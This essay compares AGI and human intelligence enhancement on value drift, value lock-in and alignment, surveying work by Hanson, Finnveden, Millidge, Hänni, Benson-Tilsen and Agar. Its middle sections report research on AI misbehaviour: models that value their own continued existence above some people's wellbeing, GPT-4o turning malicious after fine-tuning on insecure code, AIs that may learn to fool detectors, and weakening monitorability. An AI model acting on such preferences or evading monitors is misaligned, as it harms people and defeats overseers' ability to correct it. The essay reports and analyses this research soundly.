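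Christiano raised a further difficulty in a 2018 exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the philosophy of AI. Human values might be "hardened" against the kinds of change that occur in nature but much less robust against new kinds. In that case, the long record of fairly stable human concerns would be weak evidence about people who live among AI systems. Christiano offered this as a possible reason for worry but was not convinced by it. He thought research on value drift would do perhaps a tenth as much good as research on what motivates AI. Dai considered the two risks comparable. If superhuman AI came within about 20 years, Dai put the chance that well-meaning AI would disastrously corrupt human values at over 20%.

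Biology might therefore fail to keep human values stable just when AI arrives. AGI would then matter more, but for a different reason than Garfinkel gives, because the strange values would belong to humans.

### Whether AI systems learn the bias from human text

Garfinkel says only that AI systems *need* not share human biases. Language models might still share them, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Hanson expects them to, and according to a comment on the LessWrong post *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk*, he thinks some of the likeness will last even when AIs have become very strange. Yudkowsky and Soares, as Hanson paraphrases them, think you can infer little from a mind's training about what it will want in other settings.

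Hanson predicted that AIs would take on the values of the roles they fill, and the behavior of models in ordinary use fits this rather well. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, searched several hundred thousand conversations with Anthropic's Claude for the values its answers expressed. They found more than 3,000 different values, and the most common, such as helpfulness, professionalism and transparency, are what an employer would hope for in a consultant. But the study recorded what Claude expressed while it was helping people, which is the situation its training prepared it for, so the results don't show whether Hanson or Yudkowsky is right.

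Other researchers have tried to find preferences that nobody trained into models on purpose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single utility function could explain the choices. Such a function explained larger models' choices better, and different large models had similar preferences. Hardly anyone would defend some of these preferences. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, valued lives in some countries well above lives in others, and some models valued their own continued existence above the wellbeing of some people.

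These results depend on how researchers ask the questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested surveys meant to show which culture's values a model shares. Changing the question format altered the answers a great deal, and a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict its agreement on others. Human survey answers also shift with wording, but a list of forced choices may still be weaker evidence of a model's values than the neat utility function suggests.

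Models pick up some specifically human biases, but they don't copy them exactly. People tend to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave moral dilemmas to models and to people, and found this bias stronger in the models. Unlike most people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change when the same dilemma was reworded to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no". The researchers traced these biases mainly to the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot, not to the human text it first learns from.

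The most telling evidence for Garfinkel's view concerns how easily a model's values change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025; later version in *Nature*, 2026), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples said the insecure code was for a computer security class.

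Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at Anthropic, offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). On their account, a model learns to imitate many characters from human text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Training on examples of secretly harmful code then gives the model evidence that the assistant is malicious. This makes the model human-like in that its malice and its helpfulness both came from human writing, but a small amount of training was enough to replace the helpfulness with malice.

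A person also knows what villains are like, but a few weeks of careless programming would not turn them into one. Human text can teach an AI system what people value without giving it whatever keeps people roughly the same from month to month. One reader of Hanson's post called this a weak tether, arguing that an AI's values can change with the next software update and that it isn't clear what would replace the steadying effect of an evolved nature. Hanson replied that the relative plasticity of humans and AIs was the very point he was questioning. The experiments suggest that the reader was right about the models of 2024 and 2025, at least when someone retrains them. They provide less evidence about a model that nobody retrains, because its parameters do not change.

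### How AGI could hold values still

Finnveden and colleagues start from that last property. Their definition of lock-in, which Forethought adopted, concerns the values of powerful actors. In a later interview, Finnveden gave a simpler definition, that a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. He and his co-authors claim that AGI would make lock-in technically possible for a wide variety of goals. They mostly leave open whether anyone would want lock-in, and they allow that most people might end up with similar values after enough thought.

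They begin with how values are stored. For most of history, values survived only because each generation taught them to the next, which introduced errors. Writing helped, but a constitution doesn't show how the people who wrote it would have applied it to a case they never imagined. With AGI or whole-brain emulation, a civilisation could store an entire mind and ask it about such cases. The stored goal could be almost anything, such as making all major decisions democratically, revering a particular religion, or doing whatever a certain group of people would have wanted.

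Digital copies can last because errors can be corrected. Suppose each copy of a file has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error at any particular place in a given period, and a computer then restores every copy to whatever most of them contain. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong at that place is about three in a million. With five it is about one in a hundred million, and with eleven it is less than one in a thousand trillion. If the copies are far apart, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate effort could destroy them all.

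Somebody then has to act on the stored values, and human institutions often fail at this because the people who run them also want to survive, gain status and have sex, whatever the founders intended. AGI systems could do all the work instead, and their designers could test them in simulated emergencies and perhaps read their thoughts directly. This assumes that researchers solve the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues say that nobody has solved it yet, but they suspect that enough time and effort would produce an adequate solution. They expect misaligned AI, rather than humans, to end up in charge if no solution is ever found and people keep building more capable systems anyway.

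Even an aligned system might drift, because it has to learn. In humans, values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if AGI turns out the same way, new experience could shift its goals. To correct for this, the institution would take difficult decisions to a fresh copy of the AI, or of an emulated person, that still had the original values, and tell it only what it needed to know. Since the choice of what to tell it could bias the answer, the institution could brief several copies differently and have them argue. Systems doing routine work could return to a tested state periodically, and a majority vote among many systems would cancel out random changes.

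Christiano had made a similar suggestion to Dai. A person in a sealed room, or in cold storage, could think and mature at their own pace while AI systems competed in the world on their behalf, and the person could take control of their resources when ready. But Christiano wanted to protect the growth of someone's values, while Finnveden and colleagues describe how to prevent any change in them.

The institution would also have to survive outside threats. Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. Natural disasters large enough to threaten civilisation do so mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun, and machines with another source of energy could survive this. Loyal AI systems could far outnumber everyone else and watch them closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass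 destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. The remaining threats are alien civilisations and usable energy eventually running out. On these assumptions, the institution could last for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions.

Values could also settle without deliberate effort if invention had ended, people no longer died, anyone could easily align an AI with any goal, and no goal made an AI better at gaining power than any other goal did. The last condition would remove the selection that Hanson and Matthew Barnett expect to change values.

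### Errors that every copy shares

Dai pointed out a weakness in the argument when Finnveden posted a summary of it in October 2022. He imagined a civilisation that has locked in the aim of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs argues that a new arrangement of matter would yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's AIs share, so they accept it. Although their stored values haven't changed, they start filling the universe with something worthless by those values.

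Majority voting doesn't help here, because it removes errors only when the voters make them independently. A thousand copies with the same flaw will make the same mistake. The institution could forbid any reasoning that might lead to drift, but Dai doubted that anyone could design a filter to recognise it reliably. Locking in one arrangement of matter wouldn't be safe either, since the arrangement might be flawed from the start.

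Finnveden broadly agreed. A civilisation that keeps thinking about philosophy can't be sure what it will conclude, though it can repeat the thinking under different conditions and have many people and AIs review the arguments. He also thought any reasonable civilisation would want to do some of this thinking. The claim about lock-in is therefore strongest for institutions that refuse to think about certain questions, which Finnveden and his co-authors hope will be rare. Uncomfortably, the values most likely to last would then be those of the people who least wanted to examine them.

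### Hanson's reply to MacAskill

William MacAskill made a popular version of the argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Because people can copy software exactly, an AGI could live for ever, and a ruling ideology that relied on such systems might last as long as civilisation does. Hanson objected in his review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that immortality alone produces neither a takeover nor stable values.

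Hanson argues that immortality need not lead to a takeover, because a world of many competing immortals is easy to imagine. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. He also argues that immortality need not keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but programmers keep changing what it does, and it reliably decays. MacAskill therefore needs a power that somehow keeps its values stable and also conquers everyone else. Hanson thinks this makes the argument depend once again on foom, the sudden leap that he doubts.

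His examples work well against an argument from immortality alone, but less well against *AGI and Lock-In*, which appeared about two months after MacAskill's book and doesn't rely only on immortality. A firm changes its values largely because its founders leave and people with other aims replace them, as one of Hanson's readers remarked in arguing that firms do grow old. No firm has been able to revive its founders as they were on the first day to settle a dispute. Software decays mostly because the systems around it change and people keep editing it, but a stored copy of a program from 1990 is still identical to the original. Keeping values intact is easier than applying them sensibly in a changed world, and Hanson's and Dai's doubts about applying them support each other.

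The argument also doesn't require a sudden leap. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the leading powers agree to create the institution, which might happen slowly and by treaty. Hanson could reply that such an agreement is unlikely, but that is consistent with their argument, which is only that lock-in would be feasible. He also concludes that "forever" is not at issue, because he expects any power that dominates Earth to meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues make the same exception for aliens. A lock-in of a billion years would still be several thousand times as long as humans have existed.

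MacAskill wants humanity to avoid locking in bad values by taking time, perhaps many centuries, to work out what a good society would be, and he favours international rules that would stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson's more worrying objection is that a central power strong enough to promote such reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could itself bring about lock-in. Competition might also make values converge in the long run, but he guesses that a regulator would do it much faster. MacAskill acknowledges part of the problem, which he calls the lock-in paradox: people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

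Enhancement offers much less scope for this. A dictator whose doctors kept him alive for centuries would still depend on officers and officials with ambitions of their own, and he couldn't return a general who had changed his mind to an earlier mental state. Biology pulls people towards common drives such as attachment and the wish for status, but it can't hold them to a particular creed or constitution. Emulation is the exception among the routes that start from a human brain, because an emulated mind is software that its owner could store, copy and restart.

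AGI could therefore change human values much more than biology would allow, or keep them much closer to what they are today. The second possibility complicates the claim that AGI would change human values more. If people used AGI to lock in the values that most of them hold now, those values would change less than they would without AGI.

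## Whether enhanced people would keep human values better than AI would

AGI and enhancement could each produce minds that take over many of the decisions ordinary people make now, so it matters which would stay closer to human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would much rather rely on enhanced people, who they think would start out with human values. Beren Millidge, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued in November 2025 that enhanced people would be even harder to align than AI. But Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a team of researchers somewhat cleverer than Einstein, while Millidge has in mind millions of people with IQs that might reach 300.

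### The case for starting with humans

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the alignment problem is solvable, but that people aren't clever enough to solve it or even to tell reliably whether they have. They compare AI researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell feeling close to turning lead into gold from knowing how to do it. They object to handing the problem to an AI, as many researchers hope to do, because an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. They would rather give it to people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann, because such people might notice when they were fooling themselves.

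The plan works only if these researchers still want roughly what other people want. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned", because the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else. An enhanced person would have essentially the same brain design and emotions, whereas an AI trained to sound like a person would still be very different underneath. They make this claim only for "modestly smarter" humans. The researchers would only need to become clever enough to design an AI whose values were right and stayed right, not to stay sane while their minds grew millions of times larger.

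Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a weaker alignment problem would remain with enhanced people, because members of any group can pursue their own ends, and this matters much more when the group is building a superintelligence. They think it is reasonable to worry about a grab for power, but expect the problem to be manageable if the recruits are visibly altruistic from the start, the enhancement is slow and the institution gives them good incentives. They also want AI development to stop first, and are unsure that the plan would work even then.

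Kaarel Hänni's note *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* replies to Millidge with a more general argument. Hänni assumes that a small change in an agent's structure generally makes only a small change in its values. Humanity's values are fairly good now, so the values of a somewhat modified humanity should be fairly good too. He makes the same argument about a somewhat modified person who grows up in a somewhat modified society. In his view, people based their idea of good values on the values they already had, so the obvious way to get good values again is to form similar minds in a similar way.

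AI would depart further from the present than human enhancement would. It develops faster, so by any given date it would have changed the world more, though slowing it down could fix that. Hänni thinks AI would also have changed the world more by the time it reached any given level of ability, which slowing it down wouldn't fix. He asks readers to imagine that they have to become more intelligent and can either take a course in linear algebra, have gene therapy that changes a single variant, or let a newly trained mind take their place. He compares the last option to suicide.

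Much of the note is about society rather than minds. Hänni expects enhanced children to grow up in many different families and schools and then join existing institutions, so there would be a reason to keep those institutions. Humans would still be expensive to produce, so someone with an IQ of 100 could probably find work for a long time. Enhanced and unenhanced people would need much the same air and food. A law that stopped people from tricking the parents of a future Einstein out of their property would naturally protect the Amish too. AI systems, by contrast, might do research in an internal code, and explaining a task to a human could then take more effort than doing it. With enhancement, change would also be slower relative to human thought, so people and governments would have more time to consider each step.

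These social arguments are mostly about replacement. If Hänni is right about jobs and laws, ordinary people would keep more of their influence, and their values would still count even if enhanced people came to want somewhat different things. He favours enhancement over building AI smarter than humans for at least the next hundred years. However, he lists only the advantages of enhancement and doesn't weigh them against those of AI.

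### How amplification might change what people want

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen works on human intelligence amplification and thinks it would reduce the danger from AI. By strong amplification he means a gain of perhaps 30 or 50 IQ points. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists every reason he can think of why amplification might increase that danger instead, including some he doesn't believe. Several of these reasons concern interests and values.

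Higher intelligence might by itself draw people towards certain pursuits, such as technical puzzles they can work on alone. The enhancement method might also change people's interests, either directly or by strengthening some mental abilities more than others. People who choose enhancement might already be unusual. Someone who ignores the reasons for caution about a new brain treatment may ignore other warnings too, and parents like this may raise children who share their outlook. People who know they are enhanced may also see themselves differently and change their minds about what to do with their lives. Self-selection and self-image would have these effects even if the treatment were a placebo, so keeping the brain's emotional machinery intact wouldn't prevent them.

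Other people's reactions would add to this. Benson-Tilsen suggests enhanced people might become selfish or nihilistic if they were persecuted, and overconfident if they were the cleverest people around. He also thinks society would find it harder to instil values in them, understand what they were doing and notice when they lied. Everyone else's values might shift too, since people who felt they had lost their say in the future might stop caring about it.

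His most general worry is that enhancement would make people more capable without making them wiser. A three-year-old with an adult's strength would be a disaster unless the child also had an adult's self-control. As evidence, a reader of the essay who assumed their own IQ was 145 estimated that millions of people were smarter, yet almost none of them were trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. If intelligence does so little to improve what people choose to work on, more of it may not help much.

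In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen answers that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks, and that even values depend on understanding. This is plausible for values that people reach by thinking, such as a view about how much to sacrifice for future generations, but less so for kindness and emotional control, which he leaves out of his definition of intelligence. He also allows that people may need time more than new ideas to change their values, and raising their IQ wouldn't give them more time.

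In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen rates value drift as much more likely in brain emulation than in any other enhancement method he considers. The structures beneath the cortex have a lot to do with what people value, and they are more physically varied than the cortex, so they would be harder to model. Engineers would fill gaps in the model with whatever seemed to make the emulation run. The emulation might then reason like the original person but care about different things. Genetic methods and implants avoid this problem because they start with a working human brain.

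Benson-Tilsen is also warier of editing personality than of raising IQ. In the discussion under Hänni's note, he says that editing personality means interfering with values in ways nobody understands, and that parents or even states might use it to produce obedient children. He would probably still favour small personality changes within the normal human range. Personality could also change without being edited deliberately, since genetic variants that raise test scores may affect other traits too.

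### Millidge's six comparisons

Millidge imagines enhancement on an industrial scale, though he expects it decades later than AGI. Laboratories would make eggs and sperm from other cells, select among millions or billions of embryos, edit the best ones and grow them in artificial wombs. Companies spend roughly a trillion dollars a year on AI data centres. If each child cost about $100,000, the same sum would pay for ten million children a year. Society would soon depend on the enhanced people's decisions, as it might come to depend on AI, so they too would have to be aligned.

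He thinks humans are a bad starting point because they have selfish drives for status and power, some scheme and betray, and power tends to corrupt them. He then makes six comparisons and finds AI easier to align in each.

Developers know an AI's learning algorithm, training data and rewards, even if they can't identify every concept it has learned. Nobody knows how the brain learns. Genetic engineers would control only the genome, so they would need to know in detail how genes affect character, and each experiment would take about 20 years. But people predict one another fairly well without neuroscience, while developers who know exactly how they trained a model still can't guarantee what it will do. Hänni points out that voters and politicians have far better intuitions about millions of Einsteins than about a crowd of AIs. Both knowledge of how a mind was made and familiarity with similar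 minds become less useful as minds become more capable, since nobody has any experience of people with an IQ of 300.

The most important comparison is probably whose thoughts are easier to read, because schemers are dangerous mainly when nobody can detect them. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can also decode an AI's internal signals without the AI detecting it. A person in a brain scanner knows they are being scanned, and the scanner reveals only fragments of their thoughts.

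Evidence from 2026 weakens this part of Millidge's argument. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Developers can still see far more of an AI's thinking than anyone can see of a person's, but Millidge's argument requires this to remain true of much more capable systems, and monitoring is getting harder.

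AI developers also control the equivalent of upbringing. They choose the training data, and could keep an AI inside a simulation for as long as they liked. Children look for information themselves and often conclude the opposite of what an authority tells them. Millidge thinks an AI can't do this while it learns to imitate examples, though he accepts that it might when it learns from rewards. But parents have a very long record of which kinds of upbringing tend to produce decent adults. That record would be less useful for enhanced children if, as Benson-Tilsen fears, society found it harder to instil values in them.

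Developers can also pause an AI, return it to a saved state, or run copies of it under different conditions, none of which is possible with a brain. But returning an AI to a saved state doesn't undo what it has already done, such as leaking a secret or helping to start a war. Human enhancement has a different safeguard, which is that children grow up slowly. Millidge himself says that the birth of the first enhanced cohort would give people 10 to 20 years' warning, during which they could see how the children behaved, whereas companies can release a new AI model within hours or days.

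Edits to an AI can be much more precise than edits to a brain. Developers can train a behaviour away or change a particular concept inside the model, while the best available method for a brain might be crude stimulation of its reward system. But Millidge admits that when bad behaviour disappears, the AI may only have learned to fool the detector. Edits can also affect behaviour they weren't meant to change. Training GPT-4o to write insecure code, for example, made it malicious on unrelated subjects. Anyone who controls an AI can edit it, including a thief or a dictator. People are hard to edit, which makes them hard to correct but also makes it hard to make ten million of them disloyal to everyone else overnight.

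Better neuroscience might eventually make human brains as easy to read and edit as AI systems. Millidge thinks that neuroscience this advanced would also let people upload minds or build AGI directly, leaving little need for enhanced humans. He therefore sees only a narrow range of futures in which enhancement is both controllable and worth pursuing.

Developers have to align only one AI, because they can copy it exactly. Enhanced people would all differ, and even clones raised in similar homes would probably develop differently, so someone would have to align each of them. But exact copies share the same faults, so Wei Dai doubted that a majority vote among AIs could catch a flaw in their reasoning.

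Millidge concludes that if people can't align AI systems they can pause, copy and edit, they have no hope of aligning superhuman people. But all six comparisons are about how easily somebody could detect or correct bad values. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that humans need less correcting, not that they are easier to correct. Parents can't pause or edit their children, and most children still grow up unwilling to kill anyone. Only Millidge's remarks about selfish drives and corruption directly address whether humans need less correcting, and they show that some people go badly wrong, which nobody disputes.

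### Whether the rest could contain a few bad actors

Millidge asks what anyone would do if a tenth of a batch of enhanced people turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. Developers can switch off or retrain a dangerous AI with little objection, but executing, imprisoning or brainwashing a million people would be monstrous.

A reader of Hänni's note expects well below 10% of enhanced people to be psychopaths, and thinks 1% would be fine because the other enhanced people could deal with them. Human psychopaths also have a selfish reason to cooperate on AI safety, since an uncontrolled AI would kill them too. The reader thinks AI is different because it is easy to change and copy. One careless project could release a system that overpowers everyone, however careful the other projects were. The reader would be comfortable retiring and leaving the future to about ten clones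 of themselves, each enhanced by two to four standard deviations. Each clone would get different genetic edits so that they had no error in common.

Giving the clones different edits can make a bad majority much less likely. Suppose each of the ten clones has a 1% chance of turning out badly, independently of the others. The chance that six or more do is about one in five billion. If all ten instead have the same edits, and there is a 1% chance that those edits damage a person's character, the chance of a bad majority is about 1%. A real programme would be somewhere in between. Families would choose differently and children would grow up in different places, but most clinics would probably pick variants from the same few genetic studies.

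Containment also depends on who has access. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen says that strong moral majorities usually restrain people who deviate from them. If only a few people can use a powerful technology, deviants may capture it, or the few who have it may begin to deviate. If nearly everyone can use it, the majority grows stronger too. This argument for wide access doesn't fit easily with the selected team of altruists that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Benson-Tilsen thinks that restricting enhancement to good people is largely infeasible and morally fraught, so he assumes that anyone could have it.

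Wide access to enhancement protects well against crimes that a majority can stop or punish, but less well against someone who could engineer a pandemic alone, because a thousand equally clever and well-meaning people might find out too late. Whether a 1% rate of psychopaths is acceptable therefore depends on how much damage one person can do, which would probably increase with intelligence.

Containment would also fail if the enhanced formed a separate caste that ordinary people couldn't restrain. Replying to another reader of Hänni's note, Benson-Tilsen says this is unlikely, at least for the first few generations. Parents would take up the technology gradually and want different amounts of it. The genetic effects that clinics can currently use account for only about 20% of the variation in IQ, and the rest comes from other genes, the environment and chance. He therefore expects a broad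 continuum, in which even the cleverest people would have rivals not far below them. His argument assumes that many families would make their own choices. If a few factories produced ten million children a year, all selected as strongly as possible, those children might be much more like a caste.

### Whether human values are in the brain or in the culture

According to Millidge, enhancement would be the better strategy only if human values needed a human brain, or if humans had some special access to them that AI could never gain. He rejects both ideas. He thinks the morals people most want to pass on are mainly cultural and linguistic. Societies developed these morals because people who have to live together benefit from cooperating, and the morals often conflict with the selfish desires people are born with. Since people pass them on through language, a language model can learn them. He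 adds that current models already understand contemporary morality well and can apply it to fairly new cases.

However, understanding a value is different from having it. A successful con man understands honesty because he needs to know what his victims will trust. The version of GPT-4o that recommended enslaving humans presumably had as much knowledge of morality as the original. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what goals an AI would have, so evidence that it can pass an ethics exam does little to address their concern.

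Millidge's theory of culture is also at least as good an argument for enhanced people as it is for AI. If children mainly learn their morals from the people around them, enhanced children can learn them too, with ordinary emotions to help. The theory would favour AI only if AI learned morals more faithfully than children do. Millidge thinks it might, since children rebel and their innate drives get in the way. But innate drives also include attachment and pity, which are part of why most people keep moral rules when nobody is watching.

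The two sides are partly trying to preserve different things. Enhanced people would probably keep human drives, including the wish for status and revenge. A well-trained AI might have none of those drives but follow people's stated ideals more consistently than people do. Hänni imagines an extreme case in which enhanced people build a sealed dome for themselves and kill everyone outside it. He says this would be very bad but still a human future, which he considers important. Judged by people's stated ideals, however, the people in the dome would have kept human values much worse than a gentle AI would.

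If morality grew out of people's need to cooperate, it may weaken when one party no longer needs the other. A superhuman AI might not need ordinary people, and neither might a large population of people with IQs of 300. Hänni replies that it is easier to empathize with similar beings, and that most people think it very wrong to kill or rob anyone. The history of how powerful peoples have treated weaker ones suggests that such empathy and moral beliefs offer some protection, but not reliably.

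Millidge also doubts that human values would survive the change well and, like Hanson, points out that past societies would think badly of today's values. The argument that whatever enhanced descendants come to value is right by definition would apply equally to AI. Hänni responds by distinguishing what a society would conclude through careful reflection from whatever happens to replace it, and he thinks a gradual human path is closer to reflection. The pace and manner of enhancement therefore matter as much as its biology. If a government ordered a generation of obedient geniuses, for example, their values would not come from careful reflection, even though their brains were human.

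### How large an enhancement the smoothness argument covers

Hänni's main assumption can be written as an inequality. If s is an agent's structure and v(s) is its values, then a change from s to s′ must satisfy

|v(s′) − v(s)| ≤ L × |s′ − s|,

where L is the fastest rate at which values can change as structure changes. If L is small, even a moderate enhancement is safe. If it is large, a slight change to the brain could alter values a great deal, and the function would still be smooth. Hänni doesn't estimate L, and it probably differs from one part of the brain to another. A change to memory may matter less than an equally small change to whatever makes people love their children.

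Puberty suggests that some changes have large effects, since within a few years a person with the same genes and family acquires new desires and often new loyalties. The reader who proposed the ten clones thinks puberty could also provide a test. If higher intelligence makes goals go astray, then in cleverer people the motives that emerge at puberty should vary more, or become stranger, than those present in early childhood. The reader didn't know whether anyone had looked for this in twins.

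Smoothness also rules out only a sudden jump. It does nothing to prevent drift over many rounds of enhancement.

The size of the enhancement therefore matters a great deal. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If scores followed a perfect bell curve, which they don't at the extremes, people would reach high scores naturally at these rates:

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | Natural frequency |
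|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 150 | 3.3 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 205 | 7 | 1 in 800 billion |
| 300 | 13.3 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ |

Benson-Tilsen expects that selecting or editing embryos with existing polygenic scores would raise IQ by about 50 points. A score that explains a ninth of the variation in IQ has a correlation of one-third with it (the square root of 1/9), so selecting embryos ten standard deviations above average on the score would raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

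For a child who would otherwise have been average, that means an IQ of 150. On the bell curve, over three million living people score at least that high, and they care about recognisably human things. For an enhancement of this size, the case for enhanced people therefore relies mostly on observing people like them and hardly needs the smoothness argument. The comparison is imperfect because people with an IQ of 150 today did not get it through strong selection for particular variants, and they live among people who vastly outnumber them. Nobody has seen a society in which they are the majority. Hänni applies his argument to both individuals and humanity as a whole, and a society can change abruptly even if each of its members has changed only a little.

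The same 50 points would take someone from 145 to 195, a score that about one living person would reach on the bell curve. This is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by a step or two beyond Einstein. The smoothness argument matters here because it has to extend what people know about a handful of geniuses a little further. Benson-Tilsen's eventual goal is many people seven standard deviations above average, at about 205. He doesn't want to go higher, because further changes to the process that makes humans would add needless risk.

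The case is different for an IQ of 300, which is so far beyond human experience that the number has no clear meaning. Even 205 is near or beyond the limit, since only a little over 100 billion people have ever lived. Millidge warns that adding up genetic effects may not work at such extremes. If it does, his argument about ignorance is convincing, because no study of existing people could show what people with an IQ of 300 would want. The smoothness argument offers little reassurance about so large a change, and Hänni applies it only to people who are "somewhat" modified.

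Hänni also expects biology to limit enhancement. Brains can't grow much larger, the human gene pool contains a finite number of useful variants, and changing how the brain learns by editing the genome would be very hard. If he is right, enhancement may stay for a long time within the range where living people still provide some evidence. AI has no comparable limit, because developers can keep adding computing power.

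Even at 300, an enhanced human might be closer to present humans than an AI would be, depending on which differences matter. The enhanced human's brain would be more familiar, but an AI trained on today's writing might have more familiar opinions. Hänni accepts that AI would share a meaningful amount of human culture but still regards a new way of learning as a very large step. Nobody has measured how much each kind of difference changes values, so the comparison at that level is mostly guesswork.

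Modest enhancement has the better case, provided it stays modest. Someone would have to hold parents and governments to a limit such as 205, and a country that wanted to go slightly higher could always say it was only one more small step.

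## The view that enhancement changes the standards people judge by

The philosopher Nicholas Agar would also limit enhancement, mainly to protect people's values rather than their safety. He thinks that people who became far cleverer than anyone alive would stop caring about much of what they care about now, and that this gives them a reason to refuse enhancement even if they would be glad afterwards to have accepted it. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2011) worry about almost the opposite, that cleverer people would have more power but the same motives as before.

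### Agar's reason to refuse

Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what humans can reach now, but rejects radical enhancement, which raises them far beyond that. In *Destiny and Desire* (2021), the philosopher Russell Blackford repeats some of Agar's examples of radical enhancement: an intellect that dramatically exceeds Albert Einstein's and a life much longer than Jeanne Calment's 122 years. By this definition, an IQ of 150 would be a moderate enhancement and an IQ of 300 a radical one.

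The argument depends on what Agar calls transformative change, a change in someone's mind or body that warrants valuing their experiences and achievements very differently. He illustrates it with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace humans with "pod people" who keep the humans' memories but have no emotions and want above all to convert everyone else. In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies (2017) interprets Agar as claiming that being a pod person isn't objectively bad, since pod people are satisfied with their lives. On this reading, Agar also claims that a human would still be making a mistake in becoming one, even knowing that they would later have reason to be glad of it.

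Agar has to explain why radical enhancement is worse than other changes in values, such as those that come with growing up. Part of his answer is that activities have internal goods as well as external ones. Chess can bring prize money, an external good, but also the experience of slowly developing a talent, an internal one. The computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could evaluate 200 million positions a second. A player with a brain implant that did the same would win more prizes, but Agar thinks the player would lose much of what makes chess worth playing. *Truly Human Enhancement*, a review of Agar's 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replies that such brilliant people would presumably find other problems that challenged them.

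Agar also expects radical enhancement to damage relationships. If a woman enhances her mind and her partner doesn't, their shared interests may become too simple for her, and the relationship may come to resemble one between an adult and a child. If both enhance, he thinks their new interests would probably diverge. In *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job*, Agar and McDonald (2017) consider the possible loss of relationships a compelling reason for almost all humans to reject too much enhancement.

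Agar admits that there is "something a bit tragic" about growing up. Children lose interests that mattered to them, but they gain a long period in which their interests are fairly settled and they can make lasting plans. He therefore thinks it would be unwise to take a "Peter Pan" pill that kept someone a child for ever. Radical enhancement might never lead to a settled period, because any reason for taking one step would also be a reason for taking the next.

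### A bias towards what people already love

Davies connects Agar's argument with an idea from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen thought people should have a conservative bias towards valuable things that already exist. If someone could destroy a beautiful statue and make a slightly better one from the stone, the gain in beauty would not by itself justify doing so. A large enough gain could outweigh the bias. Friendship is probably the most convincing case, because someone who would drop a friend for a wittier one doesn't really understand friendship.

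On Cohen's view, a person can admit that their enhanced self would have a better marriage, by any standard they recognise, and still have a reason to keep the marriage they have. A simple comparison of values before and after enhancement leaves out this reason.

Agar puts the argument in terms of species. He holds that some experiences are properly valuable for humans and may have no value for other beings, and that radical enhancement would probably produce beings who aren't human. Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) pointed out that his summary of this argument omits key premises. Davies thinks the argument works better without the appeal to species. A young radical may dread growing up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father, and have good reason to prevent it, even though ruthless capitalists are human. The argument then depends on how important a value is to the person who holds it.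 This makes it more plausible but also narrower, since someone who dislikes who they are, or cares little about their relationships, has much less to lose.

Davies also doubts some of Agar's predictions, because Agar gives no positive reason why two partners who enhance equally should grow apart. A woman who loves Bach might move on to music too complex for anyone now alive to imagine, but she would probably still love music, and so might her husband. Even if only one of them enhances, they could still share food, sex, travel and conversation. Many marriages keep their value when one partner develops dementia, although Davies grants that couples would prevent the dementia if they could, and that radical enhancement might open a wider gap between partners than dementia does.

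Agar concludes that the threat to relationships is a reason against radical cognitive enhancement, but not a decisive one. His position is awkward because the worry applies only when an enhancement is very powerful, which is when its benefits are likely to be largest and so most likely to outweigh the loss.

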